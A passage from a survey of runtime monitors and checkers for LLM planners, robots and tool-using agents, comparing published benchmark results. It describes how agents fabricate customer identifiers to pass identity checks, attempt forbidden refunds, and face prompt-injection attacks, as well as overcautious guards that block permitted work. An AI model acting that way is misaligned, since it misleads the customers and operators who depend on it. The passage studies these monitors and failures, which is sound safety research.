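Models have since become much better planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested newer models on 360 new tasks modeled on those of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the earlier standard set. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model added in a later version of the paper, solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 when given up to 30 minutes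 per task. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when all names were replaced by random strings.

These results refute the LLM-Modulo paper's claim that language models cannot plan by themselves. A checker is still useful, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and some valid plans now run to hundreds of steps, too many for a person to verify by eye. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL only to grade the answers and never returned its error messages to the models, so their experiment doesn't show how many of those 115 tasks the model could have solved with a few rounds of repair.

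## Experiments in simulated households and with robots

Nobody has a complete specification of a kitchen, because some objects are hidden in closed cupboards, grippers slip, and no one can list everything that could happen to a hot pan. A checker therefore works from a partial description that people wrote or the system learned by acting. The check-and-repair cycle can still stop bad proposals, but its checks are only as reliable as that description.

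### Preconditions written by hand

In *CAPE*, Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of using precondition errors to repair a robot's actions. They wrote preconditions for each of the robot's skills, such as "walk to" or "pick up". A language model proposed a step in free text, and a smaller model matched the text to the closest available skill. A program then compared the skill's preconditions with the current state. If one failed, the system prompted the language model for a corrective action.

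The corrective prompt had three levels of detail. The least detailed version contained only the fact that the task had failed. The "implicit cause" version named the action and the object, as in "I cannot open the fridge". The "explicit cause" version also gave the unmet precondition, for example that the robot had no free hand. Another variant added three worked examples of errors and their corrections.

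The simulated tests used 100 tasks, such as "make breakfast", in seven scenes of VirtualHome, a household simulator. The physical tests used Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, on six tasks in two scenes each. In the table, "executable" means that no step of the plan broke a precondition, and "correct" means that human judges thought the plan achieved the task.

| Method | VirtualHome: correct | Executable | Spot: correct | Executable |
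|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.2% | 72.5% | 16.7% | 41.6% |
| Next most likely action, no message | 38.9% | 76.4% | 13.3% | 75.0% |
| Failure only | 41.1% | 97.6% | 18.3% | 75.0% |
| Implicit cause | 42.2% | 97.9% | 20.0% | 75.0% |
| Explicit cause | 42.6% | 98.3% | 31.7% | 100% |
| Explicit cause with examples | 47.0% | 98.6% | 45.0% | 100% |

In the simulator, nearly all the gain in executability came from telling the model that its step had failed. The explicit cause helped more on the robot, although that test had only 12 combinations of task and scene. More detailed feedback had a clearer effect on recovery from individual errors. In VirtualHome, the model got past 26% of its precondition errors after a bare failure message, 33% with the implicit cause, 42% with the explicit cause and 64% with examples. Trying the next most likely action got past only 4%.

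Even when almost all of the plans ran, more than half were still wrong. The checker could only test whether each step was possible, because nobody had written a formal goal for "make breakfast". In Blocksworld, VAL also tests whether a plan reaches the goal.

At each step, SayCan, an earlier method, picks the action with the best combination of feasibility and likelihood, as estimated by the language model. With perfect knowledge of feasibility, all its VirtualHome plans were executable, but only 28.9% were correct, fewer than with no feedback. Raman and colleagues explain that the step needed to unblock a task often had too low a likelihood, so SayCan chose another feasible action. The best version of their own method, which also changed how the system matched text to skills, reached 49.6%. They emphasize the gain of 20.7 points over SayCan, but the gain over no feedback was 11.5 points.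 They also assumed that the robot carries out every skill perfectly.

### Prohibitions written by hand

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) adds rules about what a robot must not do, whereas preconditions rule out actions that are impossible. A person states a rule in English, GPT-4 translates it into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formula. The system then compiles all the formulas into one automaton, which tests each proposed action. When the automaton rejects an action, a language model explains why to the agent.

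One rule required the robot to turn on the coffee machine before picking up a book. When the agent proposed to grab the book first, the monitor rejected the step, and the agent went to the coffee machine. Other rules required something to happen later, so the monitor also checked the agent's decision to stop. In the same run, the agent put the book on the shelf and declared the task finished. The monitor rejected this because the rules now required the agent to take the mail to the office table and visit the television.

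Yang and colleagues tested 20 household tasks in VirtualHome, with one to five rules at a time. One set of rules covered only the order of visiting rooms, and the other also covered objects. A run counted as safe if it broke no rule.

| System | Rooms: success | Safe | Objects: success | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent unaware of the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
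| Monitor, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Monitor, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The perfect safety rate follows from the induction argument, since the simulator gave the monitor the true state. The main empirical finding is the 98% success rate, which means the agent nearly always found a permitted route after a rejection. But the tasks were easy, because each had a solution within the rules and the prompt contained an example with the exact action sequence for the goal. Mistranslated rules made the monitor less safe and more obstructive.

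In tests on a Spot robot with up to ten rules per task, the monitored agent succeeded in 98% of runs and broke no rule. An agent given the rules only in its prompt succeeded just as often, but only 34% of its runs were safe, and none with more than five rules were. In three further tests, a rule contradicted the task. The monitored system aborted, while the unmonitored agents continued and broke the rule. These results depend on correct formulas and no mechanical failures.

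Later papers on robot guards report similar effects. According to *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), RoboGuard, which filters plans before execution, cut the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into runtime guards. In a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behavior from a weak robot controller, the full set of guards raised the success rate from 10% to 40%, so guards can also help a robot complete its task.

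### Learning the rules by acting

Writing preconditions for every skill takes expert time, so other systems learn them. *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives its system only the names of the actions, the object types and the vocabulary for stating facts. The system must infer the PDDL preconditions and effects from what happens when it acts.

PSALM-V keeps a belief between 0 and 1 for each candidate condition of an action. When a language model first suggests, for example, that picking up a block requires an empty hand, the belief in that condition starts at 1. It falls to 0.8 if the model doesn't repeat the suggestion in the next round, and to 0.66 if the model suggests the opposite. In every round, the system draws a set of rules from these beliefs, so a condition with belief 0.8 appears in about four draws out of five.

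A language model then proposes a plan, and the system simulates the first five steps under its current rules. If a step breaks a precondition, the system discards it and samples another, until it has five valid steps. It doesn't check later steps in advance. This is a check-and-repair cycle in which the system repairs the plan by sampling new steps, and the checker may be wrong.

The plan runs until an action fails. The environment gives no reason for the failure, so a language model diagnoses it. If the system's description of the scene was wrong, for example because an object was missing, the model corrects the description. Otherwise it guesses which precondition was unmet, and the system updates its beliefs. The classical planner Fast Downward then searches for a complete plan under the new rules. The loop ends when an executed plan reaches the goal.

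In ALFRED, a 3D household simulator where the agent sees only part of the scene, PSALM-V succeeded in 74% of tasks. RoboGPT, the best earlier system, succeeded in 60%, and Claude 3.7 succeeded in 37% when planning directly. PSALM-V also won every game in two simpler environments, RTFM and Overcooked-AI, but so did GPT-4o without any learned rules.

Learning took 158 executed actions and 24 restarts in ALFRED. Zhu and colleagues measured the contribution of the five-step check by removing it.

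| Environment | Rule accuracy with → without the check | Restarts | Executed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | 91 → 76 | 24 → 29 | 158 → 151 |
| RTFM | 100 → 100 | 10 → 59 | 135 → 306 |
| Overcooked-AI | 100 → 100 | 13 → 72 | 119 → 463 |

Rule accuracy is an F1 score, which combines the share of learned conditions that are right with the share of true conditions that the system found. In the two games, the check prevented many failed attempts but didn't change what the system eventually learned. In ALFRED, it improved the rules but didn't reduce the number of actions. Having a language model guess the reason for each failure mattered more. Without that step, the system took 1,097 actions in RTFM. Zhu and colleagues don't report task success for these reduced versions.

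A robot arm also had to rearrange up to five colored blocks in three tasks. PSALM-V learned the rules of Blocksworld perfectly in an average of 9.3 actions, but met only 66.7% of the goal conditions. In one run, the arm put the blue block on the wrong block, an execution error that correct preconditions can't prevent.

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as its main model of the world and corrects it with learned rules. The agent proposes an action, and the language model predicts whether it will succeed. After the action runs, the system compares the prediction with the result. A language model uses recorded successes and failures to write rules such as "making something fails if no table is nearby", then translates them into short Python functions that each return a verdict, a reason and a suggestion. The system also records which materials each product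 requires and where the agent has seen things.

From then on, a rule overrides the language model's prediction whenever the two disagree. If the verdict is "fail", the agent receives the reason and the suggestion and must plan again. After a set number of attempts, the published algorithm returns the last proposal even if it never passed.

The main test was Mars, a survival and crafting game with altered rules. For example, cows may shoot arrows. The reward mostly counts achievements, and the score gives extra weight to rare ones. The figures are averages over seven altered worlds.

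| Configuration | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 3.6 | 4.0% |
| Language model predicts outcomes, no rules | 3.8 | 4.1% |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 5.5 | 7.4% |
| Rules correct the predictions | 6.7 | 15.3% |
| Same, without removing bad rules | 1.5 | 1.6% |

The setup in the second row is close to a judge model, and it added almost nothing. The same rules doubled the score when a program enforced them rather than the agent reading them. The last row concerns a step that keeps only the rules that correct the most wrong predictions, which left six rules. Without this step, noisy and conflicting rules made the agent perform worse than it did with no rules.

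WALL-E 2.0 used 5,600 steps in the environment, while DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning program, trained for a million steps and earned a higher reward of 7.9. In ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks, WALL-E 2.0 completed 98% of 134 tasks after four rounds of learning, compared with 74% for a plain ReAct agent.

### Requiring a confirmed explanation

A repair is possible when its preconditions hold, but it may still fix nothing, as when an engineer replaces a working part of a stalled machine. *OntoAct* (October 2026) therefore requires some actions to be based on an explanation that the current evidence supports. An ontology, a formal vocabulary of types, relations and conditions, defines what such an explanation can contain.

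Before acting, a language model reads old maintenance logs and turns each incident into a general pattern. For example, a log might describe a machine that stopped because the storage feeding it was empty and nothing was arriving there. Refilling the storage fixed the problem. The pattern includes both conditions and the repair.

A different machine stops with its storage empty, and nobody has checked whether material is arriving. The agent hypothesizes that the storage has run dry. The verifier marks a hypothesis as confirmed if every condition holds, refuted if any reading contradicts a condition, and open otherwise. It would judge the next action as follows.

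| Proposed action | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refill the storage | Empty, inflow unknown | Blocked, the hypothesis is open |
| Inspect the inflow | Empty, inflow unknown | Allowed, observations need no hypothesis |
| Refill the storage | Empty, no inflow | Allowed |
| Replace the storage | Empty, no inflow | Blocked, the pattern prescribes a refill |
| Refill another storage | Empty, no inflow | Blocked, the hypothesis doesn't concern it |

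If the inspection finds material arriving, or the fault remains after the refill runs, the hypothesis is refuted and the agent needs another one. A blocked proposal goes back to the model with the failed and unresolved checks. The agent gets two proposals per turn in the factory tests and five elsewhere. At the limit, the system hands the last proposal and its verdict to the executor, even if the proposal is still blocked. *OntoAct* describes the verifier as "a step toward auditability, not a safety guarantee".

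In the main benchmark, Tacit-FLE, a factory built in the game Factorio has one hidden fault. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna without extended reasoning. IfR, the strongest competing method, learns rules in ordinary language. The agent reads these rules, but no program enforces them.

| Factory | Repaired: ReAct | IfR | OntoAct | Useless repairs per case: IfR | OntoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (28 cases) | 39.3% | 64.3% | 78.6% | 6.4 | 1.9 |
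| Medium (36) | 52.8% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 11.9 | 2.4 |
| Large (40) | 45.0% | 65.0% | 90.0% | 17.8 | 1.6 |

With the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, OntoAct repaired all 36 medium cases and made 0.44 useless repairs per case. The other agents compared still made about 8 to 14 per case, so a better model alone did not stop them from replacing healthy parts. However, the same researchers created both OntoAct and the benchmark, and they supplied an ontology suited to factories.

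OntoAct and IfR also learn different things from the logs, so checking doesn't explain the whole gap. A narrower comparison in Mars used only resource requirements that both systems had learned correctly. OntoAct's first proposal broke such a requirement in 70 of 245 cases. The verifier caught all 70, and none of the 136 commands sent to the game broke one. With IfR, 20 of the 107 commands issued did.

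OntoAct earned an average reward of 7.8 across the seven altered worlds of Mars, compared with 6.2 for a ReAct agent with access to the same records. In ALFWorld, OntoAct completed 132 of 134 tasks and WALL-E completed 129, a difference too small to matter. But OntoAct made only 13.7 model calls per task, compared with 28.8 for WALL-E, mainly because WALL-E uses a language model to predict each outcome, while OntoAct runs a symbolic check.

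WALL-E earned a reward of only 4.4 in the Mars comparison, compared with 5.3 for plain ReAct and the 6.7 that Zhou and colleagues report for WALL-E in the same seven kinds of world. The two tests used different language models and learning data, and OntoAct's developers had to rebuild parts of WALL-E that were not public. The benefit of learned rules evidently depends heavily on such details.

### A 65% reduction and its price

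Dantas and colleagues count ProbGuard among the runtime monitors that best combine ease of deployment with demonstrated safety gains. Its best-known result, from the original study by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), *ProbGuard*, is a 65.37% reduction in unsafe behavior by a household agent. That result is for ProbGuard as a warning system rather than as a check that blocks actions.

ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. From 30 recorded runs of a task, it counts how often one combination of facts follows another. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 times, so that step gets a probability of 17%. The resulting Markov chain gives the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current one.

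If this chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The warning states which rule the agent may break and gives the evidence, but the agent can ignore it. The tests used GPT-4o-mini on tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of household hazards.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
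| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

With warnings, the share of runs with a violation fell from 40.63% to 14.07%, a relative drop of 65.37%. Completion also fell, from 59.38% to 47.74%, so the agent finished about a fifth fewer tasks. Wang and colleagues describe this as retaining 80.4% of the baseline, which is easy to misread as completing 80.4% of tasks. At least 38% of runs with warnings ended with neither a violation nor a finished task.

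Warning was still better than stopping. With a threshold of 0.3, stopping led to about as many completed tasks as warning did, but twice as many unsafe runs. The strictest setting eliminated 93.6% of the unsafe behavior but also reduced the number of completed tasks by more than four-fifths.

A shield checks whether the agent can still avoid harm whatever the environment does, while ProbGuard estimates risk from how often similar runs ended badly. ProbGuard's estimates therefore depend on how well those runs represent the next one. Wang and colleagues calculate that certifying the household models to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs, far more than thirty. Even a certified model could miss a danger that the facts chosen for it don't describe.

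### When a learned rule is wrong

A learned rule can forbid actions that would work or allow actions that would fail. An agent that has opened the fridge many times, always while holding nothing, may make the first kind of error and learn that it can't open the fridge while holding something. But a robot with two arms could hold a dish in one hand and open the door with the other. If the robot has to keep holding the dish, the false rule prevents it from reaching its goal.

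This kind of error can persist because the checker never lets the robot open the fridge with a dish in hand, so the robot never sees the success that would refute the rule. Testing rules against old records doesn't solve the problem either. In ALFWorld, OntoAct accepts a precondition if at least one recorded success satisfies it and none contradicts it, and an accidental regularity passes that test. PSALM-V's random draws partly address the problem. A condition with belief 0.8 is missing from about one draw in five, so the agent occasionally has a chance to try the action when the condition isn't met.

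NeSyC, another system in the *OntoAct* comparison, was too strict. In Mars, its learned conditions blocked planning so often that the agent mostly waited, and its average reward was 0.9. In Tacit-FLE, it fixed none of the 104 faults, though it also made no useless repairs. Rules can also be fairly accurate but useless for planning. When Claude 3.7 wrote the ALFRED rules in one attempt, their accuracy was 76, but planning with them solved no tasks.

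The opposite error is a missing condition. If an agent hasn't learned that making a tool requires a table, the checker allows the attempt, it fails, and the agent learns the rule from the failure. In a game this wastes a few steps. With a real robot, the failed attempt might break something, and a real kitchen can't be reset as ALFRED was for PSALM-V's 24 restarts.

Some harmful actions succeed, such as starting a microwave with a fork inside or leaving the room while the stove is on. PSALM-V and WALL-E 2.0 learn from whether actions work and goals are reached, so they can discover that an action is impossible but not that it is forbidden. Someone still has to write rules against harmful actions, as Yang and colleagues did for the safety chip, or label the unsafe states, as ProbGuard requires.

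## Tool-using agents checked one call at a time

A customer-service agent acts only through software, so the system can log every call the agent makes and every result it receives. The checker therefore avoids problems that arise with robots, such as objects hidden in closed cupboards and grippers that slip. But the rules are harder to check. A company's service policy runs to several pages of prose, many of its rules depend on what the customer has said, and the booking system will often process a forbidden refund exactly like a permitted one.

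### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Many tests of such agents use τ-bench, a benchmark from 2024. Each task gives the agent a written policy, a set of tools and a database. A second language model plays the customer and gradually reveals what the customer wants. The 50 airline tasks involve booking, changing and cancelling flights, and the 115 retail tasks involve orders, addresses and returns. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that a correct conversation would have left. τ²-bench, released a year later, adds customer-support tasks for telecom and checks whether plain-English statements about the outcome are true.

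A score based only on the final state misses rule violations that still produce the correct state. For example, an agent that cancels the right reservation without first looking it up gets a full score. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) measured how often unguarded agents skipped a required lookup on airline tasks that require a database change. They did so for 33.8% of the changes they made with GPT 5.4, 14.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Measuring conformance or safe success therefore requires auditing the trace as well as the final state.

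### A trigger, a condition and a response

A rule in *AgentSpec* names an event, the conditions to test when it occurs, and what to do if they all hold. This one guards bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to send $100 to Bob, the rule checks whether Bob is a verified family member. If he is, the transfer goes ahead; otherwise, the user must approve it first. Each condition is a short Python function written for the application.

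*AgentSpec* tested its rules on agents that write code, do household tasks and drive cars. The coding agent received 750 risky requests and tried to run a program for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. Most of the unflagged programs belonged to two categories in which the agent had not written the faulty code requested. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%. *AgentSpec* reports that 58 of the flagged programs were judged harmless on inspection, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

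In the household simulator, the rules eliminated hazardous actions in all ten categories, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The driving agent obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. People had written these rules from the test sets' descriptions of each risk, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how well the rules handle dangers that nobody has described. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules, they prevented violations in only five of the eight driving scenarios. One of o1's household rules banned pouring altogether, which also kept the agent from watering plants.

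Testing the conditions took an average of 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the agents' runs averaged 10 to 25 seconds.

### Rules about the order of calls

Whether a call is allowed often depends on earlier calls. The retail policy in τ-bench requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a customer gave an order number and asked to return a camera. The agent opened the order and disclosed its details without first identifying the customer, even though a judge model, DynaGuard, was checking its calls against the policy.

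In their own system, Agent-C, the rule is a constraint on the trace. Before the agent opens an order, the trace must contain a call that found a customer by email. The order must also exist and belong to that customer. The trace alone doesn't show who owns an order, so Agent-C queries the database through read-only functions supplied by the tools' developers.

To check a proposal, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to determine whether any continuation could still satisfy every rule. This lets it handle rules about what must happen later. For example, if the agent must close every file it opens, opening one doesn't break the rule because the agent can still close it. When the model tries to end the session, Agent-C checks whether the trace satisfies every rule as it stands. If a file is still open, the run ends with an error status. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that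 ends normally complies with the rules, but a run that ends with this error leaves the file open.

How Agent-C repairs a rejected call depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, it can erase the call from the output and have the model write another, with a penalty against repeating the same violation. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities that this requires, so with their models Agent-C sends the whole prompt again. If Agent-C runs out of retries, it executes nothing and adds an error message to the model's next prompt.

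Kamath and colleagues ran all the τ-bench tasks and 34 hostile ones in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They compared four setups with three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3. The table's last column shows results for the largest size on ordinary retail tasks.

| Guard | Conformance, all Qwen3 tests | Safe success, Qwen3-32B, retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% |
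| DynaGuard, a judge model | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec rules | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Perfect conformance follows from the proof, so the empirical finding is that the safe success rate more than doubled. With DynaGuard, the judge model, that rate fell below an unguarded agent's, so DynaGuard prevented more correct runs than it enabled. The comparison with AgentSpec is less reliable because Kamath and colleagues wrote both sets of rules. They say AgentSpec has gaps partly because it cannot refer to the database's contents, but its conditions are Python functions, so another author might have closed some of those gaps.

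Stronger models gained less from Agent-C. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's conformance from 77.4% to 100% and its safe success rate from 71.8% to 75.2%. For GPT-5, conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% and safe success from 66.1% to 70.6%. If both measures cover the same runs, Agent-C removed violations from about 23% of Claude's runs, but only about 3% more runs ended in safe success, so most of the runs that would have broken a rule instead failed without breaking one.

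For some hostile tasks, the right result is a refusal that follows policy. In one, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, but the policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its instructions included this policy. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

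Even 100% conformance doesn't show that every call followed the policy, for two reasons. First, the policy allows refunds to an *existing* gift card, but the published rule accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name. It relies on the refund tool to reject a card that the customer doesn't own. Second, the policy requires the customer's explicit approval for some actions. A solver can't interpret a conversation, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records the approval in the trace. If the model calls this tool when the customer hasn't agreed, Agent-C will treat the approval as genuine.

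### A policy written for each request

A company can write one policy for all its customers, but no single policy works for a personal assistant with access to email, files and a bank account. A payment is appropriate if the user asked the assistant to refund someone, but not if they asked for a summary of their inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to write a new policy for every request. This model sees only the request and the tools' documentation, so instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or email can mislead the agent but can't influence the policy.

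A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of calls, and the system compiles it into an automaton. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the automaton starts in a state where the agent may read the list of invoices but not pay anything. Reading the list moves the automaton to a second state and stores the result. The agent may then pay, but only to Acme and only an amount that matches the stored invoice.

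A call's purpose is sometimes ambiguous when the automaton first processes it. Suppose the agent must forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and it starts by searching the inbox. The search could serve either task, so Sapien keeps both interpretations until a later call fits only one of them.

When Sapien denies a call, its message includes the argument that failed, the condition it failed, and that condition's code. The agent also has the whole policy in its prompt from the start.

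Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo, which has 97 short tasks, and Toolathlon, which has 108 long tasks and more than 600 tools, but not on τ-bench. They used two Gemini models (3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). Depending on the model, agents completed one to five fewer AgentDojo tasks with Sapien than without a policy. On 20 Toolathlon tasks, each run with all four models, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy. False blocks caused some of the losses. In one case, the policy required the name in the request, "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

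To measure security, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, while a simple list of allowed tools, also written for each task, ruled out 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, where the attacks used the same tools as the task, Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks and the list ruled out 32%. Most of the remaining attacks depended on content. A policy can fix the recipient of an email, but no symbolic rule can decide whether the text is a faithful summary. Sapien can ask a judge model to decide, but the researchers assumed in this analysis that an attacker could always fool it.

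The symbolic part of each check took less than a millisecond, but writing the policy took far longer. With Gemini 3.8 Flash on Toolathlon, writing the policy took 148 seconds per task, and the average total time rose from 548 to 679 seconds. The increase was smaller than the policy-writing time partly because the agent needed about 20% fewer steps on tasks it solved both with and without Sapien. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that seeing the permitted order of steps helped the agent plan. On AgentDojo's short tasks, average times rose from 12–62 seconds to 66–144 seconds, depending on the model.

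### The Verifier Tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) reach a far more pessimistic conclusion about checking calls. They ran 2,970 episodes on τ-bench with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three setups. In the first, the model called the tools directly. In the second, the same model also served as a planner, which chose the next step, and a verifier, which could reject the proposed action and explain why. The third added the company's rules to the verifier's prompt. After three rejections in one turn, the system accepted the last proposal anyway.

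An episode counted as a success if the database ended in the right state, and as a safe success if an audit of the trace also found no violation. Token use is relative to the setup without a verifier.

| Model | Verifier | Airline: success | Safe | Tokens | Retail: success | Safe | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 22.7% | 0.0% | 1.0× | 21.2% | 0.0% | 1.0× |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General | 25.3% | 0.7% | 2.7× | 20.0% | 0.0% | 2.6× |
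| GPT-OSS-20B | With policy | 23.3% | 0.0% | 2.8× | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B | None | 28.7% | 0.7% | 1.0× | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.0× |
| GLM-4-9B | General | 26.0% | 5.3% | 2.2× | 5.5% | 4.4% | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B | With policy | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2× | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0× |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, but the rate of safe success never rose above about 5%. They call this a "safety-capability gap" because the verifier detects violations but the agent can't find a compliant alternative. The "verifier tax" in the paper's title refers to the tokens that verification adds.

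The experiment used a small judge model as its verifier, so it does not test symbolic checking. The verifier did not cause the low safe success rates, which were also near zero without it. Overall success hardly changed either. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, it was 22.7% without a verifier and 23.3% with the policy-aware one.

Accepting a call after three rejections made little difference to the results, though it looks like an obvious flaw. Only 28 episodes reached that point, and recalculating the results as if the system had aborted instead changed one episode from success to failure. In those 28, the verifier gave the same reason three times in a row, so more retries would probably not have helped.

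The 94% interception rate, for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, is harder to interpret. The paper reports it per proposal in one place and per episode in others. With the same model and tasks, the audit found unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of all episodes. The agent filled in customer details that neither the customer nor any tool had provided, then used them to pass the identity check. If the verifier stopped nearly all violations, it is odd that nearly all episodes still contained one.

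The likely explanation is that the verifier was instructed to approve any call that searches for a customer, since the agent needs such calls to identify them. The verifier would therefore approve a search containing a made-up identifier, which the audit would count as a violation.

The audit may also have been too strict. It counted any identifier that did not come from data the agent had retrieved. Read literally, that would include an order number the customer had typed. The paper's main example of a safe recovery is an airline episode with GPT-OSS-20B and the policy-aware verifier. The customer wanted a refund for a booking made "10 hours ago", but the record showed that it was more than a day old. The verifier blocked the refund, and the agent explained the rule and offered a transfer to a person. Yet the results table gives a safe success rate of 0.0% for this combination of model,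 verifier and domain. Either the example came from a different run, or the audit found a violation in an episode that the researchers describe as safe.

The underlying problem is real, however, because a model's text looks the same whether it copied an identifier from the customer's message or made one up. A check therefore has to establish where the data came from. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier without a source earlier in the session, but they didn't test one. Sapien's rule that a payment must match an invoice the agent has read works on the same principle. Agent-C's identification rule prevents the agent from opening an order that belongs to someone else, but it accepts any email address without checking who supplied it.

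When there was no software error, episodes with a rejection by the verifier succeeded only slightly less often than episodes without one (18.7% against 21.3%, counting unsafe successes). The main problem was that these models failed about four times in five even without a rejection or a software error. Episodes with both did much worse, succeeding 7.7% of the time. The models almost never recovered safely. In retail, no episode with a safety rejection ended in success, although GPT-OSS-20B had only three such episodes.

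The verifier also accounts for only part of the tax, because the setups with a verifier had a planner too. Both ran on every turn, even when the agent only asked a question or looked something up.

### Naming the missing step

Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard also uses a judge model, but it checks only calls that would change the database. For each of these calls, the judge receives the full conversation, the company's policy and a tool-specific checklist that a language model wrote from the policy. It marks every requirement as met or not met. If it blocks the call, it explains in one to three sentences what is missing and what the agent should do next, for example that the agent has not yet offered travel insurance or asked the customer to confirm the booking.

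Kang and colleagues compared it with ToolGuard, a symbolic alternative whose checks are Python functions generated from the same policy. These functions can use the call's arguments and look up facts in the database, but they can't access the conversation. By the researchers' count, 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. A booking call is the same whether or not the customer has agreed to it, so a checker given only the call must return the same answer in both cases.

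Each of the 50 airline tasks was run four times and counted as solved only if all four runs succeeded. In 24 of the tasks the right response is to refuse, and in the other 26 the agent has to make a change. The last column gives the average number of extra conversational turns on those 26 tasks.

| Agent | Guard | All tasks | Refusals (24) | Changes (26) | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 46% | 18 | 5 | – |
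| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 52% | 21 | 5 | 5.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 58% | 24 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 72% | 23 | 13 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 58% | 24 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 78% | 24 | 15 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 48% | 18 | 6 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 44% | 19 | 3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 60% | 24 | 6 | 3.0 |

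With every model, ToolGuard blocked more than 70% of the calls it checked, including most calls on tasks that required a change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably solved 13 of those tasks without a guard and only 5 with ToolGuard. A symbolic checker can therefore do more harm than good when it lacks the facts its rule depends on.

PolicyGuard's gains came almost entirely from refusals. With GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it made the agents refuse correctly every time, but they completed no more of the required changes than before. A task counted as solved only if all four runs succeeded, which also rewards consistency. Gemini's average success rate on a single run was 70.0% without PolicyGuard and 69.5% with it. Outside the airline domain, PolicyGuard helped the GPT 5.4 agent solve only one more task in retail and one more in telecom, out of 114 in each.

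The judge model wrongly rejected one booking change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" instead of a plain "yes". The agent failed that task in three of four runs, although it had succeeded every time without a guard. In another case, the judge wrongly accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and only the booking software caught the shortfall. When customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the share of refusal tasks that the guarded agent solved in all four runs fell from 100% to 87.5%, while the unguarded agent's share stayed at 75%.

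### What an informative rejection adds

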